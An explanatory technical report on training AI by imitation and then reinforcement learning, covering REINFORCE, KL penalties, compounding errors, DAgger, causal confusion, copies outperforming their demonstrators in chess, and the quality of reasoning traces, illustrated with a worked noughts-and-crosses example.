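# Learning from human demonstrations and comparisons, then by reinforcement: from game-playing to reasoning systems

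## What the method does and the terms it uses

Many strong AI systems learn in two stages. First, a program learns to copy people from records of them doing a task. Then it makes its own attempts, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the program more likely to do what scored well. This procedure has produced Go programs, chatbots, and systems that write out solutions to mathematical problems. These systems differ mostly in where the score comes from. It can come from the rules of a game, a check against a known answer, or a second program that has learned to predict human judgements.

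Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is small enough to work through by hand. In one position, Crosses holds two opposite corners, Noughts holds the centre, and it is Noughts' turn. Noughts can take one of the two remaining corners or one of the four side squares. Taking a corner loses, though it looks natural, because Crosses must block the diagonal by taking the last corner, and that block makes two threats, of which Noughts can stop only one. Taking a side square keeps the draw, because the forced block then makes only one threat.

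Suppose ten casual players have reached this position in recorded games, and seven of them took a corner. A program that copies them faithfully will take a corner about 70% of the time and lose the way they did. In the second stage, the program plays out the position repeatedly against a competent opponent, scoring −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and 1 for a win. Games in which it takes a corner score −1 and games in which it takes a side score 0, so training makes it choose sides more often, without anyone having to explain the double threat to it.

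A program learning noughts and crosses doesn't need to copy first. In a long task, however, a program that starts by acting at random may never do anything that earns a score worth learning from. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, adds that exploratory interaction can be costly or unsafe on a physical machine. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a survey of the mathematics, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) report that language models trained only by copying generally do worse than models that go on to the second stage. They attribute this partly to the second stage finding good answers that the human examples did not contain. The two stages can also be repeated. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, notes that the published recipe for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 goes through both stages twice, using the model's own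 best outputs as the examples for the second round of copying.

### The vocabulary

Eight terms carry most of the load in what follows. The examples come from the position above.

- Policy: the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The copied policy gives 0.7 to "corner" and 0.3 to "side".
- Trajectory: the sequence of situations and actions in one attempt. One complete game is a trajectory.
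- Demonstration: a recorded trajectory of someone doing the task, which serves as an example to learn from. Each of the ten recorded games is one.
- Comparison: a judgement that one of two trajectories or answers is better than the other. "The drawn game is better than the lost one."
- Reward: the number that scores an attempt. Here it is −1, 0 or 1.
- Reward model: a network that learns from human data to predict how good a trajectory is, and whose prediction then serves as the reward. After enough comparisons, it should score an unseen draw above an unseen loss.
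- Reinforcement learning (RL): training a policy on its own attempts, so that actions followed by higher reward become more likely. "Side" climbs from 0.3 towards 1.
- KL divergence: a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If RL takes the policy from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence from the old policy is about 0.79; had nothing changed, it would be 0.

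The same terms apply to language models, which write in tokens (words or pieces of words). The situation is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the trajectory is the whole answer. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, just as the probability of a player's moves in a game is the product of the move probabilities. Zeng and colleagues give an example in which a student asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The demonstration is a polite reply with an apology and a new deadline. The comparison ranks that reply above one telling the student to say they were busy and that professors have to deal with it. Imitation applied to a pretrained language model is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A pretrained model is one that has already learned to predict the next token across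 a very large body of text.

People can compare parts of attempts instead of whole ones. In robotics, a person often watches two short clips and picks the better one. *PrefO2O* (2026), a paper on learning from such judgements, defines a clip as a fixed-length sequence of situation-action pairs and also lets the person answer "no difference".

KL divergence needs a little more care, because it turns up in both stages and points in opposite directions. For a policy $\pi$ and an older policy $\pi_0$ it is

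$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

The sum runs over the possible actions. The order of the two policies matters, since swapping them in the example changes the answer from 0.79 to 1.03. Zeng and colleagues show that SFT amounts to minimising the divergence with the human expert first and the model second. In the RL stage, the usual method for language models subtracts from the reward a multiple of the divergence with the current policy first and the reference policy second. The reference policy is the copy of the model that RL started from. SFT therefore moves the model towards the human expert, and the subtracted term keeps it close to the SFT result during RL.

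### Three uses of human data

In this procedure, a learner can copy what a person did, infer what the person wanted, or ask which of two results the person prefers. People describe all three as "learning from humans", which obscures the different ways they depend on the human.

Imitation requires a person who can do the task. It is ordinary supervised learning, with situations as inputs and the person's actions as the right answers. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), Pomerleau used it to train a network while a person drove a van, with the current camera image as the input and the person's steering direction as the desired output. The training objective doesn't distinguish good actions from bad ones, so in the noughts-and-crosses example, the seven corner moves out of ten all count as right answers. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*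 (2026), on training reasoning models, makes the same point about SFT, which raises the probability of every example answer whatever its reward. That is why developers typically filter out the wrong answers first.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what a person wanted by looking for the reward that would explain their behaviour. Ordinary RL works in the other direction, starting from a reward and looking for behaviour. The inverse method suits tasks where the reward is hard to write down. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), give the example of driving, where a driver trades off several things at once and would struggle to say how much weight to give each one. The person's actions must be aimed at a goal, and the learner needs a correct account of how well those actions serve it.

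The second condition matters more than it may seem. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) starts from "observed, optimal behavior". Under that assumption, the learner has to conclude that the seven players who took a corner like corners or like losing. Abbeel and Ng assume less: they treat the expert as trying to maximise a reward. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) reviews later work that explicitly models the person's uncertainty or mistakes. It notes that this work still assumes the person's way of acting stays fixed over time, which is false of anyone still learning the game. A learner that gets the reward right has a substantial advantage over one that copies, because it can judge moves that no demonstrator made. The same review cites a 2007 result by Syed and Schapire that a policy found this way might outperform the human.

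To give a preference, a person only needs to be able to judge the result. Someone who falls for the corner trap every time can still say that a draw is better than a loss. *PrefO2O* gives this as the reason comparisons are often easier to provide than demonstrations, and Zeng and colleagues add that for language models they are typically cheaper to collect. But *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that good preference data on a large scale can be expensive and slow to gather, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) adds that human ratings are inconsistent. The method therefore uses a reward model, a network that learns to predict people's judgments from a limited number of pairs and then scores the far larger number of attempts that RL needs.

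How much easier judging is than doing depends on what the judge sees. The casual player can reliably judge between two finished games. But if the same player compares two boards, one just after a corner move and one just after a side move, they will presumably choose the corner seven times in ten, because seeing why the corner move loses takes the same skill as avoiding it. Judging an essay or a long proof can be more like comparing those two boards than comparing finished games.

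Training can combine these uses. The standard recipe for chatbots uses demonstrations in the first stage and comparisons in the second. When rules or a program can compute the reward, as in a board game, the second stage may need no human data.

### How a rewarded action becomes more likely

The second stage needs a way to turn a score into a change in the policy. The basic method is the policy gradient, and its classic form is the REINFORCE rule that Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, set out and analysed. In current notation, after one attempt the policy's adjustable numbers $\theta$ change by

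$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r - b)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

For each action $a_t$ that the policy took in situation $s_t$, the gradient term on the right of the formula is the direction in which to change $\theta$ to make that action more probable next time. The sum adds up these directions over the whole attempt. The factor $r - b$ is the reward minus a baseline, such as the average of past rewards. It makes $\theta$ move in the summed direction if the attempt went better than the baseline, and in the opposite direction if it went worse. The step size $\alpha$ sets how far $\theta$ moves.

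In the noughts-and-crosses position, a single number $w$ can control the policy through the logistic function, so that the probability of a side move is $1/(1+e^{-w})$. The copied policy has this probability at 0.3. Its average reward is −0.7, since the corner loses and the side draws, and this average can serve as the baseline. With $\alpha$ set to 1, if the program tries a side square and draws, the reward is 0.7 above the baseline. The update reinforces the move by raising $w$ by 0.49, which increases the probability of a side move from 0.30 to about 0.41. If the program instead tries a corner and loses, the reward is 0.3 below the baseline. The update penalises the corner move by raising $w$ by 0.09, which increases the probability of a side move from 0.30 to about 0.32.

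Single steps are noisy, and in a richer game many of them point in the wrong direction. Williams proved that the average step lies in a direction that increases expected reward and, with one common step size $\alpha$, equals $\alpha$ times the gradient of expected reward. Here the average step is 0.21. It would still be 0.21 with a baseline of zero, because a baseline that does not depend on the action taken changes the spread of the steps but not their mean. The proof does not show which baseline to pick, and Williams could report only a general belief that comparing each reward with a running estimate works better than using no baseline.

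Two properties of the rule matter for the rest of this report. The first is that it assigns credit crudely. When a single reward arrives at the end of a game, the rule gives every move in that game the same credit or blame, so it penalises Noughts' sound opening in the centre along with the corner blunder that lost the game. Only repeated play corrects this, because the centre opening also appears in drawn games and the blunder does not. Learning from long trajectories therefore takes many attempts.

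The other is that the policy can learn only from actions it tries. In the example, the average step is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the current probability of a side move. At 0.3 that gives the 0.21 above. If all ten players had taken the corner, the copy might give side moves a probability of one in ten thousand, and the average step would shrink to about 0.0001, roughly two thousand times smaller. The reward would be as informative as before, but the program would almost never try the move that earns it. So the demonstrations supply a starting level of skill and also largely determine which actions RL can learn about.

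### Where the parts came from

These methods existed before they were combined. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* described a neural network for steering a van at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988. That version learned from simulated road images, and a 1991 version learned by imitating a human driver. The REINFORCE paper appeared in 1992. Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem of inferring a reward from behaviour in 1998, Ng and Russell gave algorithms for it in 2000, and Abbeel and Ng developed it into a way of learning a task from an expert in 2004.

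AlphaGo, the Go program that DeepMind published in 2016, learned first by imitating expert moves and then by RL. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained deep RL systems on rewards learned from human comparisons. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* traces the use of this approach in language models to Ziegler and colleagues in 2019, and credits Ouyang and colleagues in 2022 with using it to make models more helpful and truthful. DeepSeek-R1 followed in 2025, with a short round of imitation before RL on reasoning problems.

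## Copying the expert's actions

Given $N$ recorded situations $s_i$ and the actions $a_i$ that people took in them, imitation minimises the negative log-likelihood of those actions:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

A term in the loss is small when the policy gives the recorded action a high probability. In the noughts-and-crosses position where seven players in ten took a corner, a policy that takes a corner with probability $p$ has a loss of $-0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p)$. This is lowest, at 0.61, when $p = 0.7$. A policy that takes a side square 99% of the time would almost never lose the game from this position, yet its loss is 3.23, about five times as high.

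The logarithm also forces the policy to give some probability to every action that any demonstrator took, because a recorded action's term grows without limit as its probability approaches zero. The best copy therefore reproduces all the human choices, including blunders, in their recorded proportions. This variety is useful in a task with many good answers, such as writing a letter. When variety is unwanted, a developer can make the policy always take its most probable action. This removes the mistakes that only a few people make, but the policy then repeats the common ones consistently, so here the program would take the corner every time.

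For a continuous action such as a steering angle, developers often minimise squared error, which is equivalent to maximising the probability of the demonstrated actions under a policy that predicts a bell curve of fixed width. The best prediction is then the average of what people did in the same situation. If half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a policy that predicts the average steers straight into it. A policy for such a task needs to predict a distribution that can have two peaks.

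### How errors grow with the length of the task

The loss covers only situations that the demonstrators reached. Once the policy acts alone, its own actions affect which situations come next, and it can reach some for which it has no examples. Researchers call this distribution shift.

The problem appeared early, in ALVINN, a network that steered a van. Pomerleau reported in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that it could learn in under five minutes by watching a human driver. But he also pointed out that a person steers down the centre of the road, so the network never sees an example of recovering from a bad position. More competent driving would not help much, because competent drivers rarely drift. Pomerleau's remedy was to shift and rotate the camera images in software, so that the van appeared to be off-centre, and to calculate the steering that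 would bring it back. Road geometry makes that calculation possible, but few other tasks offer a similar way to work out the correct action.

A simple model shows how much a missing recovery can cost. Suppose the copy slips with probability 1% at each step of a 100-step task. The chance that it never slips is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If it can correct every slip at once, it loses one step per slip, and it expects one slip, so it loses about 1 step in 100. If it can correct none, then step $t$ is lost unless all of the first $t$ steps went well, and the expected number of lost steps is

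$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-\epsilon)^t\right] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon T^2 \quad \text{when } \epsilon T \text{ is small}$$

with $\epsilon$ as the slip rate and $T$ as the length. For 100 steps the exact sum is about 37. (That this matches the 37% above is an accident of choosing $\epsilon T = 1$.)

| Steps in the task | Steps lost if every slip is correctable | Steps lost if none is | $T^2\epsilon$ |
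|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 10.9 | 25 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 37.2 | 100 |

The last column is the general bound. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the extra cost of imitation can grow with the square of the task's length. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected total cost of a policy $\pi$ when each step costs between 0 and 1, $\pi^*$ for the expert's policy, and $\epsilon$ for the copy's average error rate in the situations the expert reaches. Then

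$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

The bound is more than double the loss in the simple model because an average error rate doesn't show where the errors fall. A copy that always went wrong on the first step and never afterwards would also have a 1% error rate over 100 steps. If that first error can't be repaired, all 100 steps are lost, which equals the bound. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a worst case of this type and a milder one by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. The paper's formula for the milder case gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps at a 1% error rate, the number expected if a second slip cancels the first.

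### Asking the expert again: DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a fix called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The expert also labels situations that the copy reaches but the demonstrations lack.

1. The expert performs the task, and imitation on those recordings produces a first copy.
2. The copy runs on its own, and the developer records every situation it reaches, including ones the expert would never have got into.
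3. The expert states, for each of these situations, what they would have done.
4. The new labels join all the earlier data, and training produces a new copy from the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the developer keeps whichever copy does best in validation.

The expert can also take some of the actions during the early runs, because a poor first copy may spend its time in places that a better one will never visit. In a test on the video game Super Mario Bros., halving the expert's share of the actions each round produced a slightly greater average distance per stage (3,030) than giving the copy full control from the second round (2,980). Stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 long.

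With enough rounds, the method guarantees a policy $\hat\pi$ for which

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest average error that any available policy achieves on the situations gathered over all $N$ rounds, and the last term stays bounded as the task gets longer. The quantity $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the penalty grows in proportion to $T$. When a mistake is permanent, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again. DAgger would teach a driver to get back to the middle of the lane, but it can't teach Noughts to escape a double threat, because no escape exists. If the expert is one of the seven players who like corners, the new labels will also be corners.

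The proof requires a number of rounds of expert labelling roughly proportional to $uT$ if each round supplies unlimited data. With only a few runs per round, the number it requires grows with $u^2T^2$. In practice, the method needed much less expert time. In a kart-racing game on a track that floats in space, Ross and colleagues had a person label one lap, about 1,000 images, per round. After 15 rounds, or about 50 minutes of labelled driving at five steering updates a second, the kart no longer fell off. Plain imitation did not improve as the expert drove more laps, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries.

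Plain imitation failed in a similar way in the Mario test. The expert always jumped from well before an obstacle, so a copy that ended up pressed against one had no example to follow and often stayed there. DAgger learned to get free. It used 5,000 labels a round for 20 rounds, which is over five hours of play at five actions a second. The expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state, so no person had to supply the labels.

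A human expert is harder to use this way. They must say how they would steer while the car does something else, and in a real car some of the situations worth labelling are dangerous. People can supply similar labels more easily by taking over a robot when it goes wrong. DAgger also counts disagreements with the expert without weighing their consequences. A car that drives straight off a cliff may disagree with the expert only once, because the drive ends there.

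### When length carries no extra penalty

For over a decade, researchers usually took these results to mean that plain imitation is unsuited to long tasks. In 2024, Foster, Block and Misra challenged this view in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* with a new analysis of the same negative log-likelihood loss.

A simple case shows the idea. Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the learner has to choose from a finite set $\Pi$ of such policies, one of which is the expert's. The learner picks a policy that agrees with $n$ complete demonstrations at every step. A policy that departs from the expert somewhere in a fraction $p$ of runs passes this test with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-pn}$. Adding up over the whole set shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen policy satisfies

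$$p \le \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

If a whole attempt is worth at most $R$, the expected loss is at most $R$ times this quantity for an attempt of any length $T$.

This does not contradict the quadratic bound, which holds the error per step fixed as the task gets longer. But longer demonstrations contain more steps, and each step is another chance to rule out a wrong policy. The copy with the 1% slip rate departs from the expert in 63% of 100-step runs. It has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of agreeing with ten complete demonstrations, so in this setting the learner would almost certainly reject it.

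The general result holds if the range of the total payoff stays fixed as the task gets longer, the set of policies doesn't become more complex with length (which usually means using one network at every step), and the set contains the expert's policy. If every step carries its own payoff, the loss grows in proportion to $T$, which matches DAgger's guarantee. For experts who vary their choices, the guarantee still doesn't depend on $T$, but it improves more slowly, with the square root of the number of demonstrations. Foster and colleagues also showed that, without further assumptions about the policies, labelling the copy's own runs can't improve on the worst case. In their experiments, the gap between the copy and the expert didn't grow with task length, and it shrank slightly on an Atari game.

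Board games meet the first condition because the only reward comes at the end. Many video games don't, because they award points during play. The second condition is also reasonable, since one network can serve every position. The third is more doubtful, because a strong player calculates many moves ahead, and a network that answers in a single pass may be unable to represent the result. The player may also rely on knowledge of the opponent or the clock, which the board doesn't show.

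Text fits better in one respect, because the input contains everything written so far. Next-token probabilities can therefore in principle represent any distribution over answers, and a judge can give each answer a single score. But people write from knowledge that is not on the page. In the earlier example of a reply to a professor, the student knows which new deadline is realistic. A model that copies such replies learns to propose a date without having the student's reasons. People also phrase the same answer in many ways, so the slower rate applies to text. Here $n$ counts whole answers, however many tokens they contain. For a network with billions of adjustable numbers, $\log|\Pi|$ is so large that the formula gives no useful estimate of the error and shows only that longer answers need not increase it.

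The simple argument does not apply to robots. A copied steering angle never exactly equals the expert's, so the number of runs with no departure from the expert's actions is zero. Whether small differences die out or build up depends on the physics of the machine.

Missing information, too few demonstrations or a network that can't represent the expert are better explanations than length alone for why a copy fails in games and text.

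### Causal confusion

Extra information can also make an imitator perform worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. One network receives an image of the road and the dashboard, and another receives the same image with the dashboard masked. Both fit the demonstrations well, but only the second drives properly on the road, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

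This wrong rule can look accurate. In a made-up example, 1,000 frames of driving include ten stops of 20 frames each, and the light lags the pedal by one frame. "Brake if the light is on" is wrong on the first frame of each stop and on the first frame after the stop ends, so it makes 20 errors and scores 98%. But when the network drives, the light starts off, so the network doesn't brake, the light stays off, and the car never stops.

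The brake light is an effect of braking, but this is hard to see in the demonstrations because a driver who starts braking keeps braking for a while. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) also calls the failure the latching problem, because the policy latches on to its own history. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the hazard on the road as the cause of both the braking and the light. A policy that responds to the hazard keeps working when the link between the light and braking changes.

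De Haan and colleagues added a record of the previous action to the policy's input in five simulated tasks, three of them Atari games. Policies with this extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as policies without it, or never did, even though the added information should have made the tasks easier. All the policies still reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations. In Pong, the policy with the extra input predicted held-out actions better but scored worse in play.

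They also reproduce a comparison by Wang and colleagues from a near-photorealistic driving simulator. Adding the car's past positions to the input reduced the error on held-out data from 0.989 to 0.834. But when the system drove in the simulator, the average distance driven fell from 269 to 145, and interventions rose from 1.3 to 2.9. Collisions rose from 3.4 to 6.5, though the collision count varied widely. This is stronger evidence than the Atari tests because past positions are an input an engineer might sensibly include.

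De Haan and colleagues tried to repair the fault by training a single network to work with any subset of its inputs, then searching for the subset that performed best. One version of the search ran the candidates and compared their rewards. The other had the expert label situations where the candidates disagreed. On MountainCar (a car that must rock its way out of a valley) and Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot), the reward-based search closed most of the gap within tens of trial runs. The expert-label version also helped on both tasks and needed far fewer queries than DAgger, which took tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. On the Atari games, however, only the reward-based search worked. The method also needs the inputs separated into distinct factors, and De Haan and colleagues had tested it only in fairly simple simulations.

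Using comparisons does not remove the problem. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes work on three robot tasks in which reward models learned from people's preferences relied on the wrong features, even with many comparisons.

### Checking the copy

The easiest way to check a policy is to measure how well it predicts the expert's actions in demonstrations not used in training. This needs no simulator, carries no risk, and works well for comparing two policies that copy the same people. The accuracy itself is less informative. In the noughts-and-crosses example, no policy can predict more than 70% of the corner-or-side choices, because the players agree only that much. AlphaGo's copying network predicted about 57% of expert moves, but that figure alone doesn't show how well it played. When several moves are equally good, a policy can often choose a different one from the expert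 without playing worse.

The second check is to run the copy on the whole task many times and record its score, where it first goes wrong, and how often a person has to step in. For a language model, this means judging complete answers it wrote itself. The held-out loss measures how well the model predicts each token after human-written text, so it does not measure what the model does after its own mistake.

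*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) attributes the often dramatic gap between the two checks to a feedback loop in which a mistake changes the next input and makes another mistake more likely. The loop is weaker when earlier outputs have less effect on later inputs. Ross and colleagues also tested DAgger on handwritten words of about eight letters, where the only output fed back as input was the previously predicted letter. Plain imitation got 83.6% of characters right and DAgger 85.5%, a far smaller difference than in the kart game.

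Comparing changes in prediction accuracy and score helps locate the fault. If more demonstrations improve prediction but not the score, the data probably lacks examples of recovering from mistakes, and expert labels on the copy's own runs should help. If removing an input worsens prediction but improves the score, causal confusion is likely. It also helps to measure accuracy separately on the steps where the expert's action changes. In the braking example, the policy is right on 98% of all frames but wrong on every frame where the driver starts or stops braking.

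Both checks can also agree when the copy is weak. A faithful copy of the ten noughts-and-crosses players is one example, and more labels from the same players would not make it stronger.

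## Judging whether the demonstrations are good enough

Prediction accuracy and trial runs evaluate the trained model, but they don't show whether the people it imitates were worth imitating. A developer can learn a good deal about that before training anything. Imitation depends on five assumptions about the demonstrations, and each is fairly easy to test.

- The demonstrators are competent. The developer can score their recorded attempts by the measure that the finished system will face, such as games won, parts assembled or answers correct.
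- Their errors are independent. This needs a few hundred situations for which a game engine, an answer key or a much stronger player supplies the right action. If the group's most common choice is right far more often than a typical member's, the errors mostly cancel. If it does no better, the members share their mistakes.
- The recordings contain recoveries. A search for attempts that went wrong and came right again shows how many there are. If there are few, demonstrators can start some recordings from bad positions, such as the edge of the lane.
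- Demonstrator and learner have the same information and the same possible actions. The demonstrator can try the task through the learner's own inputs and controls, for example by watching only the robot's camera feed and moving only the joints the robot has. If they now fail, their earlier success depended on something the learner lacks.
- The learner can reproduce the behaviour. The developer can train it on a small part of the recordings until the loss stops falling and then look at how well it fits that same part. A poor fit has two possible causes, and a second demonstrator who labels the same situations can separate them. If the two people agree with each other much more than the network agrees with either, the fault lies in the network or its inputs. If they also disagree with each other, the behaviour itself varies.

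Competence is harder to judge than this list implies, because a group of weak players can provide better training data than any one member's results would suggest.

### Copies that beat their teachers

A program that only copies people would seem unable to do better than the best of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove this for one case. Suppose $k$ experts label the same situations in equal shares, and the copy fits unlimited data perfectly. Its policy $\hat\pi$ is then the average of the experts' policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k$. Expected reward $R$ is a weighted sum of the action probabilities, so it averages in the same way:

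$$R(\hat\pi) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(\pi_i) \le \max_i R(\pi_i)$$

A model that copies experts by choosing actions at random, in the proportions it learned from them, performs exactly as well as the average expert.

The proof no longer applies if the copy favours its more probable actions. Suppose many weak players each choose the best move in some position 40% of the time and each of six other moves 10% of the time. A copy that samples moves in these proportions also plays the best move 40% of the time, but one that always takes its most probable move plays it every time.

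A setting called the temperature, $\tau$, covers the range between the two. It raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 the best move's probability rises from 40% to 73%, and at 0.25 to 98%. Zhang and colleagues describe low-temperature sampling as an implicit majority vote among the experts, though the best move needs only more votes than any other move, as in this example, where it starts with 40%.

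If 40% of choices are still the best move but the other 60% are all the same mistake, the players are as accurate as before, but a copy that always takes its most probable move is wrong every time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts the best move's probability from 40% to 31%. The casual noughts-and-crosses players who like corners make errors of this kind. When the errors are spread over different moves, as in the 40% and 10% split, about 25 recorded choices make it 95% likely that the best move is the most common one in the data. If the best move had 30% and its closest rival 25%, reaching the same likelihood would take about 600 choices.

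Experts with different strengths can also compensate for each other's weaknesses. Suppose each of five players is perfect in a different fifth of all positions and picks at random among seven moves everywhere else. Each player finds the best move 31% of the time. In the pooled data, the best move makes up 31% of the choices in every position and each alternative makes up 11%, so the most probable move is always the best one. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this result and a similar one for a single expert whose only errors are random.

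They then tested the idea on chess. They took about a billion games from the website Lichess and trained three networks, each with 50 million adjustable numbers, to predict how a game record continues. One network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. The networks received the moves as text, with no picture of the board and no statement of the rules. Each played 100 games against each of three levels of the chess engine Stockfish. A network lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

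At a temperature of 0.001, which is close to always taking the most probable option, the networks limited to 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 500 points above an opponent takes about 95% of the points on average, so the first network was much stronger than anyone it learned from. The network limited to 1500 did not play above that level.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of variety in the data. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. In support, they found that the moves played in a given position varied most in the 1000 data, less in the 1300 data and least in the 1500 data. They could measure this only in positions that occurred more than 100 times, and most positions after about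 move 16 occur only once.

Two networks with different teachers both stopped near a rating of 1500, which might instead be as far as a network of this size can get without a view of the board. Training the same network on games by players rated 2000 would help to test this. If it also stopped near 1500, the variety of the data would not be the main limit.

The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions. In games by the network limited to 1000, a temperature of 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move compared with ordinary sampling. In many positions the choice of move hardly mattered, but in a few the sampled move would have been a serious blunder. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23% to 30%. Zhang and colleagues add that the low temperature removes errors, and that this is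 no evidence that a copy can find ideas the experts could not have had.

A developer can use the same comparison to test any set of demonstrations, by running the trained model at a temperature of 1 and again near 0. A much better score near 0 suggests that the demonstrators' errors were largely independent. A similar or worse score suggests that the demonstrators made the same errors, in which case the developer needs other demonstrators or a second stage of training with a reward.

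### Recordings of mixed quality

Most collections mix good demonstrators with bad ones. If the bad ones err at random, they do little harm to a copy that plays its most probable action. If they share a mistake, the harm depends on how much of the data they supply. Suppose strong players choose the best move 80% of the time and never make the shared mistake, while weak players choose the best move 40% of the time and make the mistake 60% of the time, as before. When strong players supply a fraction $s$ of the data, the best move has a share of $0.4 + 0.4s$ and the mistake has $0.6 - 0.6s$. The two are equal at $s = 0.2$. A copy that plays its most probable move therefore always makes the mistake if strong players supply less than a fifth of the data, and always chooses the best move if they supply more.

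Dropping the weak players would settle the question, but it would also remove most of the positions from which the copy has to learn to recover, because weak players get into trouble more often. If the strong players are available, they can label those positions, much as the expert does in DAgger.

Often nobody knows who the strong players are, but the recordings include the result, so the developer can copy only the successful attempts. Of the ten noughts-and-crosses games, this would keep the three draws, and the copy would always take a side square. Selecting by result works well there because one move decides the game. In a long game, the winner may have blundered several times against an opponent who failed to notice, and the loser may have played forty good moves and one bad one, so selecting whole games can keep blunders and discard good moves.

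Offline reinforcement learning (offline RL) learns from a fixed set of recordings, with no new attempts. It estimates how well things tend to go after each action in each situation and favours the actions with the highest estimates. Suppose one player opens well and then collapses, while another opens badly and finishes well. Neither leaves a good complete game to copy, but if their games pass through some of the same positions in the middle, offline RL can combine the first player's opening with the second player's finish.

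To improve on imitation in this way, the method needs recorded rewards and people who did different things in similar situations, with different results. If all ten noughts-and-crosses players had taken the corner, the data would hold no evidence about side squares, and any estimate of their value would be a guess. An ordinary RL program could correct a bad guess by trying the move, but offline RL can't, so an action can look good only because nobody in the data tried it. Zhang and colleagues also mention that offline RL often makes training unstable. If the demonstrators are consistently good, their rewards hardly differ, and the more complicated method gains little. It helps most when the data is mixed and a few decisions settle the result.

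### When the demonstrations are written reasoning

For a reasoning model, a demonstration is a worked solution, usually called a trace, that gives the steps before the answer. Experiments since 2025 have found that neither correctness nor authorship by a human expert is a reliable guide to a trace's quality, because a language model already has habits and skills from pretraining, and some correct solutions suit them badly.

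*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of training small models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on three kinds of solution to the same sets of problems: solutions written by people, solutions by the larger Gemma-2-27B that reached the right answer, and solutions by Gemma-2-27B that reached a wrong one. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Gemma-2-2B scored 29% after training on the human solutions, 38% after training on the model-written solutions with right answers, and 40% after training on those with wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B scored 39%, 58% and 59% respectively.

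Part of the explanation is that a wrong answer doesn't make the whole trace wrong. Chandra and colleagues read twenty traces from the larger model, ten with right answers and ten with wrong ones. Six of the traces with wrong answers had only minor faults, while four of those with right answers had fundamentally flawed reasoning. In one of these four, the model was counting the ways to choose a set of courses and reached the correct total of 9, even though it counted some combinations more than once and left others out. A filter that checks only the final answer would keep that trace and discard one with a sound method and a slip in the last line.

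The headline results need some discounting because they are the highest test scores reached at any point in training, which inflates the results for every method, especially those whose scores fluctuate most. On the harder MATH benchmark, the wrong-answer traces beat the human ones by only 2 percentage points for Gemma-2-2B, and Qwen, which already did well on such problems, gained little from the training. The GSM8K comparison used only 594 examples of each kind. Its wrong answers could come only from problems that the larger model sometimes failed, so those problems may have been harder and more instructive.

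The human solutions were also a weak baseline. After training on them, Gemma-2-2B scored 17% on MATH, the same as it scored without that training when the prompt included four worked examples. Llama scored 19% both ways. The experiment's firmest finding is that the models learned very little from these correct, human-written solutions.

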